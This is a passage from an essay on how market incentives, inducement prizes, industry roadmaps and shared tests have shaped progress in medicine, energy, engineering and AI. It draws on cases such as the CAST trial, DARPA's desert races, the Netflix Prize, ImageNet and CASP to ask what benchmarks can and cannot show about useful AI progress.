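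Competition could also explain a low elasticity. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which patients are spread evenly around a circle, and each patient's position represents the kind of drug that would suit them best. Companies place their drugs at equal distances around the circle. If m is the number of potential patients, t is how much they mind a poor match, and K is the cost of developing a drug, the number of drugs is

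N = √(mt / 2K).

Doubling the number of patients raises the number of drugs by only 41 per cent, because competition lowers prices. Companies enter until the industry's revenue just covers its costs, so revenue equals the number of drugs times the cost of developing each one. If that cost stayed the same, doubling revenue would double the number of drugs. With an elasticity of 0.23, the number rises by only 17 per cent, so each drug must cost about 71 per cent more to develop. Dubois and colleagues suggest that regulators may be demanding more evidence, or that companies may have already found the easier drugs.

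Their method has weaknesses too. They can observe revenue only in classes where a company launched a drug, so they need a statistical correction for the other classes. They also have to estimate each drug's lifetime sales from 11 years of data.

Results also depend on which stage of research a study measures. Blume-Kohout and Sood, cited by Dubois and colleagues, found that a 1 per cent larger market led to 2.8 per cent more early-stage clinical trials after Medicare began to subsidise prescriptions. A company can quickly start more trials, but if the additional drugs are less promising, approvals will rise by a smaller percentage.

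None of these elasticities measures how much patients benefited. The first effective drug for a disease may help far more than the fifth, yet each adds one to the count. Acemoglu and Linn's data include Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Finkelstein tried to estimate benefits directly. She concluded that the additional research was socially wasteful for most of the diseases she studied because it mainly helped companies take sales from one another, although the sums were small. In one case, however, the research the policy encouraged was worth more than the increase in vaccination the policy was meant to achieve.

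### Cancer trials and faster measures

In all these studies the money varies, but the way researchers measure success stays much the same. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) comes closest to testing whether money and measurement work together, because it examines how long companies must wait to find out whether a treatment works.

To show that a cancer drug prolongs life, a company has to follow the people in a trial until enough of them have died. This takes less time in trials of late-stage cancer than in trials of early-stage cancer or prevention. The delay costs the company money because a patent lasts 20 years and, as Acemoglu and Linn explain, companies usually apply for one before clinical trials begin. If a company applies a year before its trials start and the trials take four years, it has 15 years left to sell the drug without competition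 from generics. If the trials take 14 years, it has only five, and American law can restore at most five more. Managers who care too much about short-term profits will also avoid long trials.

Budish and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that companies neglect long projects, and they judge that many years of life are at stake. One possible remedy they analyse is the surrogate endpoint. In leukaemia, for example, doctors can check whether a treatment has cleared cancer cells from a patient's blood and bone marrow long before they know whether it has extended the patient's life. According to Drug Discovery News, the economists found relatively more trials and research money in some cancers where trials could use surrogate endpoints, including many leukaemias.

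The claim that measurable outcomes and commercial incentives together drive progress predicts this pattern. Drugs for leukaemia and for a solid tumour could bring companies similar sales, but a company working on leukaemia learns sooner whether its drug works and has more of its patent term left when the drug goes on sale.

However, nobody assigned surrogate endpoints to cancers at random. Doctors can take blood samples easily, which makes leukaemia easier to both measure and study, so the better science may have attracted companies rather than the shorter trials. Heidi Williams, one of the three economists, told Drug Discovery News that the public sector is more willing than private companies to invest in long-term projects. This is some evidence that trial length matters, since public funders would have little reason to support long projects if they were simply bad science. But public funders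 may deliberately choose projects that companies neglect, which weakens the comparison.

The findings also concern the amount of research, and more research benefits patients only if the surrogate endpoint is a good guide to survival. According to SciTechDaily, Williams and her colleagues recommend surrogates only where mainstream medicine already accepts them. The article mentions heart disease, where researchers validated surrogates in the decades-long Framingham Heart Study.

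### A measure that improved while more patients died

Heart disease is also where one of the best-known surrogate endpoints failed. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasonably expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in June 1987.

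Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a page in a clinical trials database, describes how the investigators first gave patients one of the drugs and identified those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already shown the desired improvement in the surrogate endpoint.

The investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. According to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that deaths from abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as common on the drugs in the preliminary results. The investigators continued to test the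 third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

The doctors were right that extra beats predict death, but wrong to infer that a drug that suppresses the beats would prevent it. The beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and a drug that suppresses them can do harm in some other way. To validate a surrogate endpoint, researchers need to compare many treatments and see whether those that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. Cancer researchers have done this for tumour shrinkage and for the time until a tumour starts growing again. These measures predict the effect on survival well for some cancers and types of drug and poorly for others, so researchers can't assume that a surrogate that works in one setting will work in another.

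An AI benchmark would need the same kind of validation. Even if higher-scoring models have generally been more useful, someone would still have to compare different ways of raising the score and measure how much each helps people with their work.

### Energy prices and solar panels

In energy technology, the clearest evidence that money affects innovation is a change in which features inventors improved. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold at the American department store Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient while its cost changed little. Engineers could measure both cost and efficiency throughout, so better measurement is unlikely to explain the change.

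In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) examined American patents from 1970 to 1994. He expected invention to depend on both energy prices and the useful knowledge available from earlier inventions. He estimated the value of this knowledge using later patents' citations of earlier ones. Both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on the number of energy-saving inventions. Patents are only an indirect measure of progress, since many never lead to a product, but Popp's result supports Mowery and Rosenberg's view that demand and supply both matter, using measures of each.

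Solar power had both a clear measure, its price, and a growing market. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) investigated why the cost of solar modules fell so quickly over 40 years. They started with an equation for the cost of a module, identified the variables that had changed, and calculated how much each contributed to the decline.

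A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea. Strong sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts to each square metre. If a module costs $200 per square metre to make and converts 10 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, it costs

$200 / (1,000 × 0.10) = $2 per watt.

Doubling its efficiency to 20 per cent would reduce this from $2 to $1, and then halving its production cost would reduce it to $0.50. In this order, the efficiency gain appears to save $1 and the cheaper production $0.50. If production became cheaper first, that change would appear to save $1 and the efficiency gain $0.50. Anyone who wants to assign causes therefore needs a consistent rule for dividing savings that depend on several changes.

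According to MIT News, higher conversion efficiency was the most important improvement in solar modules, and government policies that expanded the market played a critical role in reducing costs. This fits the argument that measurement and money together produce fast progress. But it is weaker evidence than Finkelstein's because it lacks a comparison technology with the same kind of measure but no growing market. Researchers can use an equation to calculate how much of the saving came from efficiency, but not whether engineers would have achieved the same efficiency without the subsidies. Solar power is also a case that people study because it succeeded.

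### What carries over to AI

Evidence from medicine and energy supports the idea that commercial incentives influence which problems companies work on, as Karpathy said of programming. It gives much less support to the idea that a larger market speeds up a whole field, because estimates like Acemoglu and Linn's mostly compare one part of a field with another. If researchers move from robotics to programming tools, programming tools will probably improve faster and robotics more slowly.

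No single elasticity from medicine applies to AI. The medical estimates range from 0.23 to about 4, depending on how researchers define the market and innovation, and patents and the FDA affect all of them. A drug company must convince the regulator that a drug works before selling it, so a count of approved drugs leaves out most of the failures. AI companies can usually release a model without proving to a regulator that it does what they claim, so a count of models would be a worse measure of progress. AI companies also rely less on patents, and a competitor may overtake a model within months. This could make them even more reluctant than drug companies to start research that takes ten years.

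AI companies can respond to a growing market much sooner than drug companies can. Drug research typically takes 10 to 15 years to produce an approved product, whereas a benchmark can give results within hours. Work by Budish and colleagues suggests that this speed will attract private investment, particularly to tasks that can be tested quickly. It also suggests that companies will invest less in abilities that take a long time to assess, such as giving advice whose value becomes clear only after several years.

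Solar power is an imperfect comparison for AI because their production costs differ. A manufacturer has to build every solar module from physical materials, while an AI company can copy a finished model almost for free and give all its customers an improvement at once. But running the model still takes chips and electricity, and their cost can fall through better designs and larger factories, much as the cost of solar modules did. The history of solar power is therefore a better guide to how cheap AI computing might become than to how capable AI models will be.

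The lesson of CAST applies to AI more directly because it doesn't depend on patents or factories. Doctors discovered that the drugs were killing patients only because the investigators counted deaths and had a placebo group. A benchmark can't reveal this kind of failure by itself. To find it, companies or independent researchers have to measure what happens when people use the system, and regulators generally don't require this before a model goes on sale.

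## Prizes, published targets and large public programmes

When Medicare began to pay for flu vaccinations, companies had a larger market but were free to decide what to develop for it. The sponsor of an inducement prize describes a result in advance and pays only when someone achieves it. Industries have also published shared targets without prizes, and governments have funded large programmes to reach their own goals. Prizes, targets and programmes resemble AI benchmarks more closely than drug markets do, because in each case someone chose a goal and hoped that progress would follow.

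### A century of farm machinery prizes

In 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England began holding annual shows, with medals and cash for the best new implements and machines. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, analysed the Society's records up to 1939, which cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards.

The Society published its list of prizes a year before each show, and its engineers tested the entries. They tried reaping machines on working farms during the harvest, and compared ploughs by using a dynamometer to measure how hard the horses had to pull. Judges could withhold a prize, as they did in 1877 when no entry for the sheaf-binding gold medal worked well enough. A year later they gave the medal to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

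If the Society had offered prizes for whatever inventors were already improving, prizes and patents would have risen together without one causing the other. A fixed rota removes much of this problem. From 1856 to 1872, regardless of what inventors were working on, the Society covered tillage and drainage one year, growing and harvesting the next, and the preparation of crops and animal feed in the third. Brunt and colleagues compared British patents across 12 categories of farm technology, allowing for each category's trend and for events that affected all categories in a given year. They also separately counted patents whose owners had paid £50 to keep them after three years, because people rarely pay to renew a worthless patent.

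During the rota, each additional medal in a category raised the number of patents by 8 per cent and the number of renewed patents by 18 per cent. A gold medal raised patents by 12 to 16 per cent and the number of renewed patents by 23 per cent. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1 per cent. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes brought in 23 per cent more entries, but larger prizes attracted no more entries than smaller ones.

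The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine, so inventors can't have entered to recover their costs. The advertising from a win was worth more than the cash. Evidence from the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London also suggests that publicity matters. The judges gave awards to existing inventions and announced no targets in advance, yet American patenting rose by 40 per cent more for the prize-winning technologies than for other exhibits. A comparison with technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity for promising fields may be an important reason. Most AI benchmarks similarly offer publicity, through a place on a leaderboard, rather than money.

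The agricultural results are weaker than they look. Over the full century, the prizes had no statistically significant effect on patents. Some of the medal estimates also become unreliable after adjusting for prize money, because the Society often offered both together. Inventors may have delayed their patents to coincide with a show, or patented more readily because they were about to display their machines. Some may also have switched from one kind of machine to another. The 2011 paper concluded that such switching couldn't explain the rise in patents, but in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, the version published a year later, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) accepted that it could explain part of the increase.

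Prizes at American industrial fairs seem to have been a poorer guide to merit. Khan (2021), in *Going for Gold*, found that awards at Massachusetts fairs between 1837 and 1874 were unrelated to the inventions' commercial success, and that winners tended to come from more privileged classes than patentees in general. Prizes can encourage inventors to build better machines only if the judges can recognise them, which is why the Society's field trials were so important. The trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, and this expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer contests.

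### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at home can work out the ship's longitude by comparing it with local time. For the full reward, the method had to be accurate to half a degree, which is two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, a clock could therefore gain or lose no more than

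120 seconds / 42 days ≈ 2.9 seconds a day.

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent about 30 years trying to reach this standard. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he tested his first sea clock on a voyage to Lisbon in 1736. The Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, then agreed to pay him £500 to improve it. He abandoned his second clock because of a basic flaw and worked on the third for 19 years. His fourth, which looked like a large pocket watch, met the strictest limit on a voyage to Barbados in 1764.

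The Board didn't pay Harrison in full. It recommended paying him £10,000 once he had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once other makers could produce similar ones. Harrison thought the Board had unfairly changed the rules. He eventually received £8,750 through a separate Act of Parliament in 1773. *Law and Longitude* defends the Board's interpretation of the original Act as reasonable. It was easy to measure the accuracy of one watch on one voyage, but the navy needed a method that all its ships could use. Marine chronometers were very expensive at first and came into wider use only around 1800, after other clockmakers had simplified the design.

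The longitude prize is often the first example people give of a successful inducement, but Khan (2015) points out in *Inventing Prizes* that Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large rewards for the same thing, Spain as early as 1567, and eventually given up. A clear measure and plenty of money produced no solution for well over a century, probably because nobody could yet build an accurate enough clock.

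Long-term funding may have helped Harrison more than the final reward. Royal Museums Greenwich notes that he and the Board were on good terms for 25 years. The Board supported him long before he had a watch that could win. Burton and Nicholas (2017) conclude in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* that the prize attracted key inventors and that payments along the way helped them invest in research. The evidence on those payments is mixed, however, because an earlier version of the study, Nicholas (2015), *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, reported that their timing had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered the field or how many patents they took out.

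### DARPA's desert races

On 13 March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 240-kilometre route through the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished. Carnegie Mellon University's went furthest, covering 11.78 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the course.

DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, over a different desert course of 212 kilometres. Five vehicles finished, and 22 of the 23 finalists went further than the previous year's best. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging about 31 kilometres an hour. In 2007 DARPA held a third contest, this time on the streets of a closed air force base, where vehicles had to drive among other traffic.

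A race was a good measure because anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished, teams could practise in the desert on their own, and a clever presentation couldn't make up for poor driving. The task was also achievable, as the 2005 results showed. The course changed between the races, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but an easier course alone is unlikely to explain the rise from no finishers to five in 19 months.

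Commercial use took much longer. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 with several veterans of the races, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win. A team could win the race by finishing once, but a taxi company has to avoid rare accidents over many millions of miles.

Safety also takes much longer to measure than speed. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/r. American traffic causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before its owner could be 95 per cent confident that it was no more deadly than ordinary traffic. Developers can learn sooner by counting minor crashes instead, but these may not predict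 deaths well.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, recommended films using customers' ratings from one to five stars. In October 2006 it offered $1 million for a program that could predict these ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The company released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers (Orr and Kang, *AI as a Sport*, 2024). It scored entries against other ratings that it kept secret, and displayed the results on a public leaderboard. About 40,000 teams took part.

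Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error,

√[(1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²],

in which large mistakes count for more than small ones. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the secret ratings and the winning program 0.8567. A 10 per cent improvement therefore reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the target on 26 June 2009, but Netflix never used the team's complete system. It combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers decided that the additional accuracy wasn't worth the work of running it. By then the company had also started streaming films, so it could see what customers watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what people would watch had become more useful than predicting their star ratings.

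Netflix adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, and other companies took up techniques that contestants had developed or popularised. But most of the benefit seems to have come before the last small gains on the leaderboard. Netflix had a good measure of how well a program predicted ratings, but it left out the cost of running the program and became less relevant as the business changed.

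### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered $100,000 for a computer whose answers people couldn't tell from a human's, a version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The annual contest also gave a smaller award to the most convincing program, even if it fooled very few people.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, criticised the contest in 1994. No program was close to holding a real conversation, so contestants had more to gain from tricks than from research on language. The winner of the first contest, in 1991, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, which made irrelevant answers seem natural. Shieber compared the contest to an annual prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. People would have won it by putting better springs on their shoes, without getting any closer to building an aeroplane.

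Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* lists five principles that Shieber later proposed for inducement prizes. Sponsors should award a prize only when someone deserves it, rather than every year. They should follow the spirit of the rules and let the public inspect the results. Winners should meet an absolute standard, not just beat the other entrants. The goal should be beyond current technology, but not impossibly far. The agricultural judges followed two of these principles when they withheld the medal for the sheaf binder.

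Cohn doubts that Loebner's contestants made any important progress in AI. Today's language models converse far better than any of those programs did, but they came from research on predicting text, which owed nothing to the prize. The Loebner Prize used a poor measure, and its contestants lacked the techniques to build a program that could really converse. If those techniques had existed, the same test might have worked better, because such a program would have beaten the ones that relied on tricks.

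### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The trend became known as Moore's law, and chip companies came to treat it as a timetable.

In the early 1990s, American chipmakers turned the timetable into a published plan, and companies in Europe and Asia joined them later in the decade. Working groups started from the expected density of chips up to 15 years ahead and calculated what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve, such as how fine a line the printing equipment would have to draw. They marked a requirement in red if nobody knew how to meet it. They published the last of these international roadmaps in 2016, and a successor with a broader scope followed.

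A roadmap helps because many suppliers have to improve together. A finer lens is useless to a chipmaker if the light-sensitive coating on the chip can't record the finer pattern. With a shared target, the lens company and the coating company can both invest several years ahead and expect to have a customer. An AI benchmark also gives researchers a common goal, but it usually doesn't specify which parts they need or when.

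Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists calculated in 2020 how much research it took to stay on schedule, in a paper called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They used the equation

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

They measured effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, while effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its original level, halving roughly every ten years.

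This result depends on treating every doubling as an equal step. Each doubling adds as many components as a chip already has, so anyone who counted the components added per researcher would see productivity rise. But the industry set its timetable in doublings, and keeping to it took more and more research. Chipmakers could afford this because sales of computers and phones kept growing. A forecaster who looked only at the steady curve would have missed how much it depended on rising budgets. The same could be true of AI, where spending has risen along with scores.

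Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without a roadmap. Density had already been growing quickly for decades before the first one, so the roadmap can't explain the whole trend, though it may have helped prolong it. Density also became a less reliable measure of performance in the mid-2000s, when chips began to overheat if engineers tried to run them faster, and adding components no longer increased speed as much.

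### Two programmes that had money

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. The government spent more than $400 million on it. Researchers designed machines in which many processors worked together to draw conclusions from logical rules, and they aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal.

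By 1992 the researchers had built machines that roughly reached the lower end of this range, but there was little demand for them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage. More importantly, the ministry had hoped for computers that could translate languages and understand speech, and faster inference helped little with either. People still had to write the rules by hand, and nobody knew how to write enough of them to capture everyday knowledge.

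The project therefore did well on a number that was easy to measure but was a poor indicator of the abilities the government wanted. The project also lacked the means to achieve those abilities, because later translation and speech systems learned from large collections of examples, which required far more data and computing power than researchers had in the 1980s.

DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. It included an assistant for fighter pilots, a system to help naval commanders plan battles, and a driverless vehicle for the army. The vehicle's performance was as easy to measure as performance in the later desert races, since anyone could record how far and how fast it drove. In a 1985 demonstration, it followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. It had trouble with shadows and changes in the light,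 and DARPA ended the project before the decade was over.

Twenty years later, DARPA got much better results on a similar task with $3 million in prizes, although the races cost more than that because the teams also spent money from universities and sponsors. The 1980s vehicle had been judged by nearly the same measure, but it lacked the technology to do well. Stanley had laser scanners, satellite navigation and much faster computers, as well as software methods that researchers had developed in the meantime, partly with DARPA's money.

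The assistants for pilots and commanders were also hard to evaluate, because there is no easy way to score advice given in a battle. DARPA's speech recognition work did better during the same period, after the agency introduced regular tests on shared data.

### Which targets led to progress

The successful cases had a test close to practical use. A plough that was easy to pull at a trial would also be easy to pull on a farm, and a vehicle that crossed a desert had to see and steer. The Fifth Generation project's target for inferences per second had no such connection with translation. Success also required technology that already existed or was about to appear. Money could help develop it, as it did for Harrison and the chip industry, but Spain couldn't buy an accurate sea clock in 1567.

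A prize can attract far more money than it pays out when winning brings publicity or customers. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, awarded in 2004. Prize money also didn't cover all the work on driverless taxis, which needed many more years of investment from a company that expected to profit from them.

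These conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Five vehicles achieved DARPA's goal only 19 months after the 2004 race, when it could reasonably have seemed too far ahead. Progress was also hard to predict on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Cohn also describes and in which programs had to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that seem to require common sense. In a 2016 contest no program did well enough in the first round to reach the second, but within a few years language models were getting about 90 per cent of such questions right. Cohn reports that statistical methods did far better than expected on a test designed to resist them, so this success left doubts about how much common sense the programs had.

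Stories about prizes also tend to feature prizes that someone won, or seems to have won. In 1863 a New York company offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, and people often credit the prize with John Wesley Hyatt's work on celluloid, an early plastic. Khan notes that the company never paid out and that Hyatt earned far more by selling his products. At the Royal Society of Arts, which awarded thousands of prizes, committees sometimes counted a prize as a successful inducement even if nobody had claimed it for 50 years. According to *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017), the Society itself eventually became disillusioned with prizes.

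The agricultural records are more informative than the famous cases because they include prizes that led to nothing. In the years with the best evidence, a medal raised patents by 8 per cent. That supports the weak version of the argument about measurement and incentives, but the effect is much smaller than the story of Harrison's watch suggests.

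## What happened when AI fields adopted shared tests

DARPA's speech recognition research did better in the 1980s than the rest of its AI programme, and many people in the field credit the shared tests the agency introduced. Researchers had already worked on speech and translation for decades without such tests, which allows a rough comparison of the years before and after the change. Image recognition and protein structure prediction later adopted shared tests too.

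### Speech and translation before shared tests

In the early 1960s, each laboratory that wanted computers to read handwriting tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards. As Orr and Kang recount, one method had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' tests but scored 19.6 per cent when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on these characters. Highleyman offered to send the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, though he warned that a proper standard would need to be more complete.

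Researchers in translation and speech had no common data, and their funders lost patience. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the American National Academy of Sciences that machine translation wasn't very good. It recommended funding only realistic, fairly short-term goals, and thought the science of language should come before the engineering. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), American funders inferred from the report that they should stop, and spent nothing on machine translation for more than 20 years.

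ALPAC's chairman was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1969 he published a much ruder letter about speech recognition, saying that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". His main complaint was that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything clear from it. He also thought a machine could type whatever people said only if it understood English as well as a native speaker.

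DARPA nevertheless funded a speech understanding project with numerical targets in the early 1970s. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, roughly met the targets with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. But the teams worked on different tasks with different vocabularies, so their approaches were hard to compare. The project's sponsors considered it a failure. Liberman writes that neither speech recognition nor machine translation had any American research funding from 1975 to 1986.

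### How DARPA's tests worked

In 1985 Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, planned a new speech programme to answer Pierce's complaints. It became the model for the Common Task Framework.

1. The organisers consulted the researchers, then published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for scoring it.
2. The government's standards agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the scoring software and published it.
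3. Every team received the same training data and the same practice test.
4. NIST held back the final test data for periodic public evaluations.
5. When the results came out, each team had to explain its methods to DARPA and to the other teams.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words the speaker said, S the number the program replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out and I the number it added. If someone says "buy paper towels" and the program writes "by paper", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is 2/3, or 67 per cent.

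Many people disliked the plan. Sceptics repeated Pierce's comparison of speech recognition to turning water into petrol, which no amount of measurement would make possible. Researchers said it was like being back in the first year of school. But funders could now check progress, and teams could run a scoring program as often as they liked. Because everyone explained their methods, a team that did badly in one round could borrow from the winners before the next. Liberman says many groups eventually joined without funding because taking part was so useful.

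At the first conference on applied language processing, in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal measure. In 2010, all 274 presentations at the main computational linguistics conference used published data and published evaluation methods.

Liberman also describes what usually happened to error rates in fields that adopted the framework. They fell by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the progress came from many small improvements, and a gain of 1 per cent was a reason to celebrate. One way to write this pattern is

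E(t) = F + (E₀ − F) × (1 − g)ᵗ,

where E₀ is the initial error rate, F the floor, g the share of the remaining distance that researchers close each year and t the number of years. Suppose that the error rate starts at 50 per cent, the floor is 10 per cent and g is 0.2. After five years the rate is 23 per cent. A forecaster who expected errors to keep falling by the same proportion every five years would predict about 5 per cent after 15 years, when the formula gives 11 per cent.

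When error rates on a benchmark stop falling, it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether researchers have reached the limit of the task or only of their methods. Around 2000, error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, stalled at 20 to 30 per cent, which turned out to be the limit of the methods then in use. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft cut errors on this kind of speech by about a third with a deep neural network. By 2017 Microsoft and IBM were reporting rates of about 5 per cent, close to those of professional transcribers.

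Those older methods also complicate the case for the framework, because researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon began treating speech recognition as a statistical problem in the early 1970s, more than a decade before Wayne's programme. The shared tests did not produce this idea, though they probably helped it prevail. Liberman argues that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous recordings, the contest becomes a kind of gambling game that favours statistics. Statistical methods need more data, which gives researchers another reason to share it.

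### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

Computer vision researchers had held yearly competitions since 2005, but with fairly small datasets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a much larger contest that began in 2010. That year, the older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images and 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 images and 1,000 kinds. A small group of researchers could no longer label that many images themselves, so the organisers paid online workers to do it.

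Contestants received about 1.2 million labelled training images and a separate set of test images without labels. A program could make five guesses for each test image and was marked wrong only if none matched the label. This "top-5" rule allowed for photographs that show several things, but it could also produce odd scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program could guess "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full credit if its fifth guess was right, while a program that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer but not the right one would get none.

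*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winning results:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017. The human error rate of about 5 per cent, which people often say ResNet beat, came mainly from one person. Karpathy, then a doctoral student, practised on the categories before labelling 1,500 test images himself. Many of his difficulties were with categories such as dog breeds, which most people can't name.

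Improvement sped up abruptly in 2012. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, only about 9 per cent fewer errors than the 2010 winner. In 2012, AlexNet made 36 per cent fewer errors than the 2011 winner, and from 2012 to 2015 the winning error rate fell by about 40 per cent a year. The contest hardly changed. The organisers replaced some categories, including 90 in 2012 to make room for more breeds of dog, but this would have made the test harder. The existence of a shared test therefore can't explain why progress sped up.

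AlexNet combined ideas and equipment developed elsewhere. It was a convolutional neural network, which checks every part of an image for the same small visual patterns. Researchers had built such networks in the 1980s, and banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s. AlexNet was much larger, with about 60 million adjustable numbers. Its developers trained it in five or six days on two graphics processors, which are chips that were designed for video games and can do many simple calculations at once. These chips only became reasonably easy to program for other purposes around 2007.

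ImageNet's most direct contribution was probably the training images. A network of AlexNet's size could have memorised a dataset as small as PASCAL's without learning much that applied to new photographs. The images also helped with other tasks. Scores on PASCAL's contest for locating objects had barely risen for several years until researchers adapted a network trained on ImageNet to the contest and raised the scores sharply.

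The contest also persuaded computer vision researchers, many of whom doubted in 2012 that neural networks would work well on realistic photographs. AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points on images whose labels its developers had never seen, so the sceptics couldn't easily dismiss the result. Researchers then had a quick way to decide which further ideas to adopt. For example, Freiesleben and Zezulka say that dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques for training networks more effectively, spread because they improved ImageNet results.

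Neural networks would probably have become popular again without ImageNet, though perhaps later. In 2011, networks trained on graphics processors were already winning smaller contests in recognising traffic signs and handwriting, and Microsoft's speech result came the same year. These successes also came on benchmarks, so they don't show what would have happened without any shared tests. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking helped prepare the field for deep learning.

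### Twenty-four years of predicting proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1994 biologists started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, to find out how well computers could predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

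CASP takes place every two years. Its organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just determined, or soon will, but haven't published, so nobody can train a program on the answers. Teams predict these shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score runs from 0 to 100:

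(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If 40 per cent are within 1 ångström, 70 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 75. The organisers consider a prediction that scores about 90 roughly as good as an experimental result.

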